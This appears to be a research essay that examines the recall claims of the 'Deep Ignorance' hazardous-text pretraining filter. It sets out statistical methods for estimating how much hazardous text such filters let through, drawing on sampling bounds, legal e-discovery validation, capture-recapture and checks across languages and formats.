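### The test set behind the 98 per cent

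O'Brien and colleagues divided their labelled documents into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set. The 30,330 test documents came from three sources:

| Source | Labelled hazardous | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP's document collections | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 1,027 | 6,637 |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 |

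The harmless documents in the top row are mostly general biology papers, plus some of WMDP's texts on computer security, economics, physics, chemistry and law.

About 90 per cent of the hazardous documents are either one of 2,444 papers or a rewrite of one. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the expert-labelled documents are almost all scientific papers, and they added the rewrites and the web pages to offset it. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to rewrite every hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They kept all versions of a paper in the same set so that the filter was never tested on a rewrite of a paper it had trained on.

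The rewrites change a paper's style much more than its vocabulary. The prompts for articles and lectures instructed the model to keep all technical terminology, and the exam prompt called for questions on technical knowledge likely to be unique to the document. A blocklist searches for technical terms, so one that catches the papers would probably catch most of the rewrites too. A high score on the rewrites is therefore weak evidence that the blocklist would catch the same knowledge in a forum post written in plain words.

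The web pages are the only real, non-academic text among the hazardous documents. O'Brien and colleagues adjusted a prompt until Llama 3.3 70B did well on the validation set, then had it judge about 75,000 pages from the corpus. The prompt told the model to call a text hazardous if it met any one criterion or was borderline, and to lean towards "hazardous" for technical text about COVID. These instructions are sensible for training a cautious filter, but they make the labels less useful as ground truth, because some of the 1,027 pages are presumably borderline. The published prompt omits the criteria as a precaution, so outsiders can't check the labels against them.

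### Working back from the published scores

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on the papers and rewrites alone, and again with the web pages included. They published percentages, but the percentages and the sizes of the sets are enough to work out roughly how many documents the blocklist flagged:

| | Papers and rewrites | With web pages | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published recall | 98.02% | 98.21% | |
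| Published precision | 58.28% | 44.02% | |
| Labelled hazardous | 9,782 | 10,809 | 1,027 |
| Of these, flagged | 9,588 | 10,615 | 1,027 |
| Of these, missed | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| Labelled harmless | 12,884 | 19,521 | 6,637 |
| Of these, flagged | about 6,864 | about 13,500 | about 6,636 |

Multiplying recall by the number of documents labelled hazardous gives the number of hazardous documents flagged. Dividing that by precision gives the total number flagged, and subtracting the flagged hazardous documents leaves the false positives. Because the published percentages are rounded, the false-positive count could be off by a few documents.

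The web pages added 1,027 hazardous documents and 6,637 harmless ones. The blocklist flagged all of the hazardous documents and essentially all of the harmless ones, although it flags only about 8 per cent of the pretraining corpus. This happened because O'Brien and colleagues sampled the web pages from those the blocklist had already escalated.

A blocklist with the single entry "anthrax" would also score 100 per cent on pages chosen this way. The rise in recall from 98.02 to 98.21 per cent comes entirely from adding documents that the blocklist could not miss. If all 8,538 hazardous web pages in the training, validation and test sets had been in the test set, recall would have been 98.9 per cent with the same blocklist.

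O'Brien and colleagues conclude from these scores that their filter probably removes the vast majority of the documents they targeted. The scores support that conclusion for scientific papers and for rewrites that keep the papers' terms. They provide no evidence about hazardous web pages that the blocklist passed, because the test set contains no such pages. If the blocklist caught only half of the hazardous pages on the web, the published recall would still be 98.21 per cent.

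The web pages do tell us something about precision. Llama labelled about 11 per cent of the roughly 75,000 escalated pages hazardous, so if those pages were a random sample, about nine in ten of the web pages that the blocklist removes are harmless, even though Llama was generous in labelling pages hazardous. The published precision of 44 per cent is much higher because most of the hazardous documents in the test set are papers and rewrites. Among the papers and rewrites, the blocklist flagged 53 per cent of the harmless documents, which is not surprising for a list with many ordinary biology terms.

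### Choosing test documents independently of the filter

A random sample of flagged documents is enough to measure precision. To measure recall, the developer has to choose the hazardous documents independently of the filter's decisions, because otherwise those decisions would affect the estimate.

If every test document is one that the filter flagged, measured recall is 100 per cent by definition. If the test set also includes other documents, measured recall is a weighted average of 100 per cent and the filter's real recall on those documents. Choosing test documents with a different tool helps only if that tool finds hazardous documents that the filter would miss. A second keyword list drawn from the same papers would find many of the same pages.

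The 2,444 test papers are a better sample than the web pages, since WMDP's experts chose them before the blocklist existed. O'Brien and colleagues took the blocklist's terms only from papers in the training set, so the test papers did not influence it. But the same experts chose both groups of papers, from the same database and on the same topics, so the two groups presumably share most of their vocabulary. The 98.02 per cent recall is therefore a fair estimate for papers like those WMDP's experts would pick. It is an average over originals and rewrites, and the 194 misses could be mostly one or the other. If every miss were an original paper, recall on originals would be 92 per cent.

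The test papers are also longer, on average, than the documents in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues later fine-tuned models on two passes through the forget set, a total of 305 million tokens, which implies an average of about 6,200 tokens per paper. Documents in the pretraining corpus average about 1,200 tokens. The annealing text includes 31 million documents from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, but these average only about 370 tokens, and the published samples are abstracts.

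A blocklist that needs two matches has many more chances to find them in a full paper than in an abstract. If hazardous text contained a blocklisted term once every 100 tokens on average, scattered at random, practically every full paper would contain at least two, but about 12 per cent of 370-token documents would contain fewer than two and get through. The real rate is unknown, and abstracts may be denser in technical terms than full papers. The rewrites are probably shorter than the papers, which makes the test somewhat more realistic. Still, even for academic text, testing largely on full papers and term-heavy rewrites could overstate recall on the abstracts that the model trained on.

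### No published recall for the classifier

The recall of the two-stage filter also depends on its classifier, ModernBERT, but O'Brien and colleagues publish neither precision nor recall for that model. They say it did better than two older models in early experiments but give no scores. They also don't report recall for the two stages together.

The web pages were a misleading test of the blocklist, but they would have been the right test for the classifier. ModernBERT judges only documents that the blocklist has escalated, and the 1,027 hazardous and 6,637 harmless web pages in the test set are a sample of those documents. Scoring them would have shown how often the classifier lets through a page that Llama called hazardous. Because ModernBERT learned partly from Llama's labels, the score would mainly have measured how well it copies Llama, but it would also have revealed whether the classifier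 failed on web text altogether.

The published removal rates allow a crude check of the classifier against Llama's labels. At a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter removed 0.94 per cent of pretraining documents, out of the 8.42 per cent that the blocklist escalated. The classifier therefore flagged about 11.2 per cent of the documents it received, and Llama labelled about 11.4 per cent of its sample hazardous. These similar rates suggest that the classifier is about as strict as Llama, but they don't show that the two flagged the same documents. If only half of the flagged documents overlapped, the rates could be just as close, and the classifier's recall against Llama's labels would be about 50 per cent.

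Running ModernBERT on the pages that the blocklist passed may not reliably show what the blocklist missed either. All the web pages in ModernBERT's training set were escalated ones, so the set has no labelled examples of ordinary web pages without blocklisted terms, and the classifier's scores on such pages could be too high or too low.

O'Brien and colleagues say they didn't measure how well their filters classify documents in the real corpora, because labelling enough of them would be very hard. They infer that recall must be high enough, since filtering brought the models' scores on WMDP-Bio close to chance. They may well be right, but a developer who infers a filter's recall from the model's test results can't then cite high recall as separate evidence that those results are sound.

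## Estimating how much hazardous text got through by sampling

An auditor can check what a filter missed by drawing documents at random from the retained corpus and having someone label them. Unlike a test set, a random sample can include any kind of document the model trained on, in roughly the right proportions, even kinds that nobody thought of when defining what the filter should remove. But hazardous documents are so rare in the retained corpus that the auditor has to label a great many documents to get a precise estimate.

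### The calculation and the sample it needs

Suppose a filter flagged *F* documents and retained *N*. The auditor labels *n* random documents from the retained corpus and finds *x* hazardous ones. A separate random sample of the flagged documents gives the precision, *P*. Then:

leak rate ≈ *x* / *n*

leaked documents ≈ *N* × *x* / *n*

hazardous documents flagged ≈ *F* × *P*

recall ≈ hazardous documents flagged / (hazardous documents flagged + leaked documents)

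The pretraining corpus of O'Brien and colleagues had 409,935,485 documents. Their blocklist, used alone, retained about 375.4 million of them and flagged about 34.5 million. Suppose an auditor labels 3,000 of the retained documents and finds nothing hazardous. The formulas give a leak rate of zero and a recall of 100 per cent, but 3,000 documents could easily miss something rare. If a share *u* of the retained corpus is hazardous, the chance that *n* random documents include none of it is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. The usual practice is to report the value of *u* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, called the 95 per cent upper bound:

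*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For 3,000 documents the bound is 0.1 per cent, or about 375,000 leaked documents.

If the sample does contain hazardous documents, the auditor needs the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound. It is the leak rate *u* at which a sample would contain *x* or fewer hazardous documents only 5 per cent of the time:

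Σ C(*n*, *k*) *u*ᵏ (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over *k* from 0 to *x*

Finding one hazardous document in the sample raises the upper bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and finding two raises it to about 6.3/*n*. The same kind of equation gives a lower bound. With one hazardous document in 3,000, the best estimate is about 125,000 leaked documents, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 6,400 to 594,000.

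To turn a leak rate into recall, the auditor also needs the blocklist's precision on the real corpus, which nobody has measured. If 5 per cent of the flagged documents were hazardous, the blocklist caught about 1.73 million. Up to 375,000 leaked documents would then mean a recall of at least 82 per cent. Larger samples give tighter guarantees, provided they also contain nothing hazardous:

| Documents labelled, none hazardous | Highest plausible leak rate | Highest plausible number of leaked documents | Guaranteed recall |
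|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 375,000 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 112,000 | 94% |
| 65,000 | 0.0046% | 17,300 | 99% |
| 1,125,000 | 0.00027% | 1,000 | 99.9% |

An expert who spent two minutes on each document would need about a year of full-time work to review 65,000 documents, and about 19 years to review 1.1 million. Nearly all of the documents would be obviously harmless.

The recall column depends heavily on the assumption that 5 per cent of the flagged documents are hazardous. If only 1 per cent were, the lower bound on recall from the sample of 3,000 would be 48 per cent. If 11 per cent were, roughly the share Llama 3.3 70B found among the web pages that the blocklist escalated, it would be 91 per cent. Estimating precision from a sample adds more uncertainty. Finding 20 hazardous documents among 400 flagged ones gives a precision of 5 per cent, but the true figure could be as low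 as 3.1 per cent, and recall could then be as low as 74 per cent.

If a developer used the same filter on a corpus ten times as large, with the same share of hazardous text, the sample needed to guarantee 99 per cent recall would still be about 65,000 documents. But that guarantee would allow ten times as many leaked documents, so a developer who wants to keep leaks below a fixed number has to label more as the corpus grows.

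A filter can also be good enough and still fail the test. If its recall is exactly 99 per cent, a sample of 65,000 documents will contain three hazardous ones on average, with only a 5 per cent chance of containing none. That chance rises to 22 per cent at 99.5 per cent recall and 74 per cent at 99.9 per cent. To prove 99 per cent recall, a developer therefore needs either a filter with much higher recall or a much larger sample.

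### Lessons from legal document review

Lawyers have worked on this problem for years. In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the case, and a large company may have millions of emails to go through. Software ranks the documents, and people read only the ones most likely to matter. To check how much the software missed, the lawyers draw a random sample from the unread documents. This is called the elusion test, and elusion is what a filter's auditor would call the leak rate.

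Elusion testing became popular partly because relevant documents are often scarce. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, published by ACEDS, a professional association for e-discovery specialists, explains that random samples of the whole collection become burdensome when few documents are relevant. A filter's auditor has a harder task than a legal reviewer because hazardous documents are even scarcer. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a prevalence of 1 to 3 per cent as typical or even low for legal work. In one of its test categories, with a prevalence of 0.24 per cent, a reviewer had to read about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one. In the *Deep Ignorance* example, with recall at 99 per cent, a labeller would read about 21,500 harmless documents for each hazardous one.

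Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, argue that elusion is uninformative by itself, since it is low whenever relevant documents are rare to begin with. They recommend estimating the number of missed documents and comparing it with the number found. Under their protocol, an expert labels 400 documents that the review marked relevant, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software never showed to anyone. If the lawyers narrowed the collection with keywords beforehand, the expert labels another 1,600 that the keywords excluded.

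If a sample of 1,600 documents contains nothing relevant, the confidence interval for elusion still extends to 0.23 per cent. This is slightly above the rule of three's bound because Grossman and Cormack use a two-sided interval, for which the bound is about 3.7/*n*. They also warn that sampling can't give a reasonable estimate of a very small share of a population. If 2,400 Canadians were asked whether they had received a cancer diagnosis that day, probably none would say yes, and we could conclude only that fewer than 57,000 Canadians had.

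In the protocol, Grossman and Cormack shuffle the documents together so that labellers don't know which group each one came from. They do this because reviewers' judgements change when they know how a document was classified earlier. A labeller who knows that every document in a sample has passed a safety filter will probably expect to find nothing, and may read less carefully. Mixing in some flagged documents would help. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost In re Broiler Chicken* describes a court order, in an antitrust case over chicken prices, that required a similar blind sample of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents.

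The order covered all three groups because an elusion test samples only one of them, the unread documents. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, who works for an e-discovery company, gives an example with five million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 of them relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and left four million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76 per cent. But samples of the other two groups show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant are relevant, and that reviewers marked 300,000 relevant documents irrelevant. The true recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37 per cent.

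His numbers are invented, but he also cites a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which the elusion test estimated recall at 100 per cent. An expert who labelled a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the review had classified each document, estimated it at 64 per cent. The elusion test missed the relevant documents that human reviewers had rejected, because those weren't in the unread pile.

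A two-stage filter can lose documents in the same way. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* passed 375.4 million pretraining documents and escalated the rest to a classifier, which approved 30.7 million and removed about 3.9 million at a threshold of 0.5. An auditor who sampled only the documents the blocklist passed would miss every mistake the classifier made. One who counted every removed document as hazardous would overestimate recall, as the elusion test does in Forrest's example.

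Keyword searches have a poor record in law. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant ones. They had found about 20 per cent, although 79 per cent of what they retrieved was relevant. In later government-run tests, search terms had an average recall of 22 to 57 per cent, depending on the year. These figures may not carry over to pretraining filters, because the searchers used far fewer terms than the 6,178 in the blocklist from *Deep Ignorance*, and lawyers have to keep the number of false hits manageable. Still, the 1985 study shows that people can greatly overestimate the recall of their own searches.

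Repeated testing also biases the result. A developer might sample the retained corpus, find a hazardous document, adjust the filter, and sample again until a sample comes back clean. Lewis and colleagues show that legal teams who do this tend to stop when chance has made the review look better than it is. Suppose the leak rate is 3/*n* and the adjustments don't help. Each new sample has a 5 per cent chance of containing nothing hazardous, so the chance of at least one clean sample in ten is 40 per cent. To keep the total chance of error at 5 per cent, a developer who plans for up to ten tests could allow only 0.5 per cent on each, which raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 5.3/*n*. Legal parties have reason to be careful, because courts have penalised some of them for missing the recall they promised.

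### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the labels are right. Grossman and Cormack say that two equally qualified reviewers label the same documents differently about 30 per cent of the time, so they treat a measured recall of 70 to 80 per cent as consistent with a good legal review. A language model can label 65,000 documents quickly, but it also makes mistakes.

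Epidemiologists had a similar problem with imperfect medical tests, and Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It needs two properties of the labeller. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of hazardous documents that the labeller recognises, and specificity, *c*, is the share of harmless documents that the labeller calls harmless. If the true leak rate is *u*, the labeller will call a share *q* of the sample hazardous:

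*q* = *su* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *u*)

Rearranging gives the true rate:

*u* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Suppose a language model with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity labels 650 of 65,000 retained documents as hazardous. The observed rate is 1 per cent, but the corrected leak rate is zero, because the model would produce 650 false alarms on a perfectly clean sample. If the specificity is really 99.1 per cent, the corrected leak rate is 0.11 per cent, or about 421,000 leaked documents across all retained documents. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity therefore changes the estimate by more than the leak rate the auditor was trying to measure.

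It is better to have experts read the 650 documents that the model called hazardous. If the experts never confirm a harmless document, the model's specificity no longer affects the estimate, which is the confirmed rate divided by the model's sensitivity. With 90 per cent sensitivity, the bound for a sample with no confirmed hazardous documents is 3/(0.9*n*), so showing 99 per cent recall takes about 72,000 documents instead of 65,000. The experts read only about 720 of them. It even becomes practical to show that no more than 1,000 hazardous documents got through. The model labels 1.25 million documents for this, and the experts read about 12,500, which would take one person about ten weeks.

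The weak point of this estimate is the model's sensitivity, which auditors usually measure on known hazardous documents. Documents that got past a filter are probably harder to recognise. If the model catches only half of them, the upper limit on the leak rises from 1,000 documents to 1,800. If the model never recognises some kind of hazardous document, a larger sample won't help, because the experts will never see one. This is most likely when the same model helped to build the filter, as Llama 3.3 70B did in *Deep Ignorance*. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) states that in legal review, too, recall estimates are valid only if the labels are independent of the process under test.

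### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A filter's mistakes are probably most common among documents that it almost removed, so an auditor can label more of those. In this method, called stratified sampling, the auditor divides the retained corpus into groups, samples each one separately, and adds up the estimates:

leaked documents ≈ Σ *N*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ

Here *N*ᵢ is the size of group *i*, *n*ᵢ is the number of documents labelled from it, and *x*ᵢ is the number of those found to be hazardous. The groups can be sampled at different rates, as long as the auditor knows the rate for each. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) used a design with known sampling probabilities to compare search methods fairly despite incomplete and imperfect labels.

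The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* acted on documents with two or more terms, so the retained documents with exactly one term came closest to triggering it. Suppose there are 35.4 million of these and 340 million documents with no terms. The auditor labels 3,000 from each group and finds six hazardous documents in the first and none in the second. The estimate is about 71,000 leaked documents, all in the one-term group.

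The upper bound on leaked documents is 140,000 for the one-term group and 340,000 for the no-term group. Labelling another 3,000 one-term documents would lower the first bound by about 25,000 if the same share were hazardous. Labelling another 3,000 no-term documents would lower the second by about 170,000 if none were hazardous. The no-term group accounts for most of the uncertainty because it is so large. A single hazardous document found there would add 113,000 to the estimate.

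The standard rule for dividing the labels gives each group a share proportional to *N*ᵢ√(*u*ᵢ(1 − *u*ᵢ)), where *u*ᵢ is the group's leak rate. If the leak rate is 0.2 per cent in the one-term group and 0.001 per cent in the no-term group, about 95 per cent of the leaked documents have one term, but the rule still gives about 40 per cent of the labels to documents with none. To use the rule, the auditor has to guess the leak rate of the no-term group. If the guess is too low, the sample from that group will be too small to reveal the error.

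### Comparing two filters

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An auditor can do something similar with two filters. If filter A flags *a* hazardous documents, filter B flags *b*, and both flag *m* of the same ones, then:

total hazardous documents ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

This method is called capture-recapture. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, the documents that B flags are a fair test of A, so A's recall is about *m*/*b*. For example, if A flags 900 hazardous documents, B flags 800 and they share 720, A's estimated recall is 90 per cent and the estimated total is 1,000 hazardous documents. People still have to confirm that the flagged documents are hazardous, but they don't have to read the hundreds of millions that neither filter flagged.

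The method underestimates the total when both filters miss the same kinds of documents. Suppose there are 1,000 hazardous documents, and 200 of them are in plain language that neither filter flags. Of the other 800, A flags 720, B flags 640, and both flag 576. The estimated total is 720 × 640 / 576, or 800, so A's recall appears to be 90 per cent when it is 72. Using both filters together would appear to catch 98 per cent but would catch only 78. The estimate leaves out the 200 plain-language documents because they aren't in any of the three counts used to calculate it.

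Two filters trained on the same labelled papers would probably fail in this way, and so would a blocklist and a classifier that both learned from WMDP-Bio's collection. Building the second filter from different material would help, but if the filters differ too much, for example because A catches mostly scientific papers and B mostly forum posts, their overlap will be small and the formula will overestimate the number of leaked documents. With a third filter, the auditor can check whether pairs of filters tend to miss the same documents, but still can't learn anything about documents that all three miss.

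### Planting and searching for known documents

A developer can add known hazardous documents to the corpus before filtering and count how many the filter removes. This needs far fewer documents than sampling the retained corpus, because every planted document is hazardous and so tests recall directly. If the filter catches all 59 planted documents, its recall on documents like them is at least 95 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing recall of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence requires the filter to catch 299 out of 299, or 472 out of 473.

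Lewis and colleagues calculated the equivalent figures for a legal target of 80 per cent recall. A review meets the target if it finds all 14 documents in a random sample of relevant ones, or 135 in a sample of 158. They prefer larger samples that allow some misses, partly because a single labelling mistake can make a review fail when no misses are allowed.

Their guarantee depends on the 14 or 158 documents being a random sample of the relevant ones in the collection. Planted documents aren't a random sample of the hazardous documents on the web, because somebody has to choose or write them. The result therefore has the same weakness as the 98 per cent recall that O'Brien and colleagues measured on their test set. Planting is more useful for checking whether the filter ran at all. A developer who puts 20 documents in every data source, including the annealing data, will quickly notice a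 source that skipped the filter. The developer must also track the planted documents and delete any that survive, or the audit will add hazardous text to the training data.

Auditors can also trace real pages that they already know about. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) did this with Nepenthes, software that traps web crawlers in a maze of meaningless generated pages. Two monthly crawls contained 36 pages from one such maze, and the researchers found one of them among the more than 443 million documents that FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus, had kept from those crawls. FineWeb's language filter had scored that page as English with 98.5 per cent confidence. With only 36 pages, the true survival rate could be as high as about 12.5 per cent. Survival also depended heavily on the material, as deliberately defective code from another tool survived a code-filtering pipeline 93.6 per cent of the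 time. Neither pipeline was designed to remove text on dangerous subjects.

Auditors can build a larger test set by taking pages from known websites. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) used 42 mathematics websites vetted by people, which had 16,199 pages in a 104-million-document sample of the web. Selecting documents by a subject label that a language model had assigned found 98.0 per cent of those pages while selecting only 0.5 per cent of the sample. A simple fastText classifier could match that recall only by selecting nearly half of the sample. An auditor of a hazard filter could draw up a similar list of journals and forums. But pages from the same site resemble each other, so 16,199 pages from 42 sites are much weaker evidence than the same number of pages drawn independently. The sites that experts know about are also probably those that the filter's designers had in mind.

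An auditor can search the retained corpus for hazardous text without a prior list of pages. Grossman and Cormack recommend keyword searches of the unread documents in addition to a random sample, particularly when relevant documents are rare and the searchers can guess what the missed ones look like. An auditor can also use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find retained documents similar to a known hazardous one, much as auditors of the image dataset LAION-5B searched for prohibited pictures.

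Exact searches are feasible even in very large corpora. *Gaperon* (2025) looked for leaked test questions by searching an index of pretraining text for each question's wording. Some matches were false positives, so someone would have to read the matches from such a search before counting them.

A search gives only a lower bound on how much hazardous text got through a filter. If it finds 5,000 hazardous documents, at least 5,000 leaked, but if it finds none, the corpus may still contain hazardous documents that the queries didn't match. Searches are still useful because they can find documents that a random sample of a few thousand would probably miss, and the developer can remove those documents and look for others like them.

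### Published leak estimates

In 2025 and 2026, no developer of a hazardous-text filter appears to have published a leak estimate based on a random sample of the retained text. O'Brien and colleagues reported recall on a test set. Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents their filter flagged and found that these matched the harmful material they wanted to remove, which is evidence only of precision. Rathi and Radford tested their medical classifier on 820,000 tokens of labelled educational web pages, which measures how well it labels tokens but not how much medical text remained in the corpus after filtering.

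The closest published check concerns images. *No Safe Dose* (2026) used three judges that had played no part in building the filter to assess 7.85 million images it had let through. A majority of the judges called 1.0 per cent of the images (about 78,500) unsafe, and all three agreed on only 0.1 per cent (about 7,850). Without the judges' error rates, we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. For text, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that a high percentage of the sentences classified as harmful remained after filtering for document quality, but it studied toxic language, which quality filters aren't designed to find.

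Researchers run audits like this on smaller collections. For *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a literature review, a language model rejected 2,343 papers for the second time, and the researchers then checked a random sample of 150 of them. Twelve were relevant. If the sample was representative, about 187 of the rejected papers were relevant. The review included 580 papers after the researchers added the twelve, so its recall would be about 77 per cent.

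O'Brien and colleagues could have run a similar audit with about as much labelling as they had already done. Llama 3.3 70B could have labelled another 75,000 pages, drawn at random from those that the blocklist passed, and experts could have read the ones it labelled hazardous. If the experts had confirmed none, the leak would have been at most about 17,000 documents, assuming Llama recognises 90 per cent of hazardous pages. They have published their pretraining corpus and filtering code, so outsiders could still run this audit.

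## Other languages, other formats and fragments inside ordinary documents

A filter can miss undisguised hazardous text if it is in a language the developer never tested, in a format unlike the labelled examples, or in a few sentences of a page about something else. Recall measured mostly on English scientific papers doesn't show how much of this text the filter misses.

### Text in other languages

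The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* matches exact strings. The published sample of its terms contains English phrases, Latin species names and laboratory codes. Names such as "Aedes albopictus", a mosquito, and codes such as "aav2/8" look the same in most languages, so the blocklist would probably catch some technical papers in German or Russian. But a German page about "Coronaviren" doesn't match the term "coronaviruses", and a Russian page in plain words might not match any term. The classifier that runs after the blocklist learned mostly from English text, and its recall in other languages is unknown.

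O'Brien and colleagues trained on DCLM, an English-language web corpus, which limits the amount of text in other languages but probably doesn't eliminate it. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over every line of several "English" corpora. They estimated that 0.22 per cent of the text used to train T5, an early Google model, was in other languages, even after filtering for English. For RoBERTa, a Facebook model, the figure was 0.78 per cent. If DCLM had the same share as T5's corpus, 500 billion tokens would still include about 1.1 billion in other languages.

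Models learn from such small shares. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested the English models on labelling nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in about 50 languages. RoBERTa did better in languages with more text in its training data, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7.

Developers who deliberately train on many languages have a larger problem. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited multilingual web datasets by hand in *Quality at a Glance* and found that quality was worse in languages with little text and that many texts had the wrong language label. A developer who picks a filter by language label would run the wrong one on those texts. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes a Thai corpus, notes that multilingual corpora usually go through the same cleaning steps in every language, so in practice there may be only one filter.

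The size of a language's corpus matters as much as recall. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the multilingual corpus mC4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, or about five books. A filter that missed every hazardous document would let through very little text in Javanese but could let through a great deal in Chinese or Russian.

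### How much recall falls outside English

Nobody appears to have published the recall of a hazardous-text pretraining filter by language. The nearest evidence comes from guard models, which are classifiers that screen chatbot prompts and replies. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard can score well in English and much worse in other languages because its training never exposed its decision boundary to them. HaloGuard's developers therefore tested each version on about 29,000 prompts and replies in 17 languages.

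Other results are more encouraging. The guard in *CREST* (2025) scored almost as well on low-resource languages it hadn't been trained on as on the languages it had. But its developers ran the test and reported F1, which can hide a drop in recall if precision rises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards outside English tended to lag only slightly, although it tested chatbots' behaviour and not filters. Training a filter on several languages can probably avoid the worst losses, but these results don't show that an English-only filter would avoid them.

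A filter can also fail by flagging too much. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script is enough to raise a text's "unsafe" score. A pretraining filter with this flaw could achieve excellent recall in Arabic by removing most Arabic text. Audits therefore need to report the false-positive rate alongside recall for each language. The false-positive rate can also mislead on its own, because a classifier that flags almost nothing has a very low one. *BabelSafe* (2026) compares 11 guard models and highlights low false-positive rates only for those with a recall of at least 0.5.

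### Using knowledge learned in another language

How much a leak in Persian helps someone who asks questions in English depends on how well knowledge transfers between languages. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in the other direction, from English to Persian. They continued training an English model with 572 million weights on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. In the strictest version of the experiment, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 chosen facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, so that the model could know those facts only from English.

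For each fact, the researchers compared five versions of a Persian sentence, one true and four false but plausible, and counted the one the model rated most probable as its answer. A large majority of the facts the model had learned in English didn't carry over to Persian. The model did little better than guessing on facts about people and places from the Persian-speaking world, which are far rarer in English text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found somewhat more transfer in OLMo-7B, a larger open model. Whether that model recalled a fact depended mainly on how often the fact appeared in training, but it also recalled some rare facts in other languages through transfer from English, especially facts involving names.

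These results suggest that a small leak in one language gives limited help in another. But transfer between Persian and English is a hard case, since the two share no script and almost no vocabulary, and larger models trained on many languages may transfer more. Attackers may also not need transfer, because if they suspect that a model learned a procedure from Russian text, they can ask in Russian and translate the answer.

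Testing the model only in English would therefore miss some of what it has learned. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), researchers taught a model the same material in five languages, then applied unlearning only to the English version. With one algorithm, a score for how much the model retained fell to about 0.9 in English but stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 in Chinese, German, Korean and Russian. The unlearning was weak even in English, so the gap between languages might differ with a stronger method.

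### Transcripts, scans, tables and code

O'Brien and colleagues don't give separate scores for the lectures, exams and articles in their test set. Neither they nor Rathi and Radford report results for tables, code or scanned pages, so we can only infer how filters would do on those formats from how the filters work.

Real lecture transcripts are harder to catch than rewritten papers. Speech-recognition software may turn a rare technical term into two or three ordinary words, which an exact search won't find. Speakers also tend to name a virus once and then call it "it" or "this strain", but the blocklist needs two matches.

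Scanned pages cause similar errors. If the software that converts a scan into text misreads 1 per cent of characters at random, a 15-character term survives intact 86 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁵), and a page with exactly two such terms triggers the blocklist 74 per cent of the time. If the software misreads 5 per cent of characters, as it might on a poor photocopy, the page triggers the blocklist only 21 per cent of the time. A long report with dozens of terms would still trigger it, but a single page might not. A classifier that reads whole passages probably handles misspellings better, but in a two-stage filter it never receives the pages that the blocklist failed to flag.

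Tables and code contain few of the words that filters look for. A table may name its subject only in a caption, which text extraction can separate from the numbers. Program code often uses abbreviations, and a file of genetic sequences is mostly a long string made up of just four different letters. One blocklist term, "kc207813", looks like the catalogue number of a genetic sequence, but it would match only pages that cite that entry.

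Like abstracts, other short texts can slip past a rule that needs two matches. About a third of the annealing documents in *Deep Ignorance* come from Flan, a collection of short instruction-following tasks that average about 290 tokens. If hazardous documents contain an average of one blocklisted term per 100 tokens, about a fifth of 290-token documents would get through, compared with 12 per cent of 370-token abstracts. Flan probably contains little hazardous text, but the rule would have the same weakness with any set of quiz questions.

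### Long documents scored in pieces

Rathi and Radford used classifiers that read only 1,024 tokens at a time, an eighth as many as ModernBERT, so a developer using them has to split even a fairly short paper into chunks and choose how to combine the chunks' scores. O'Brien and colleagues used the highest score. A filter that averaged the scores could miss a hazardous chapter. If one chunk of a 20-chunk book scored 0.9 and the other 19 each scored 0.001, the average would be 0.046, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the book.

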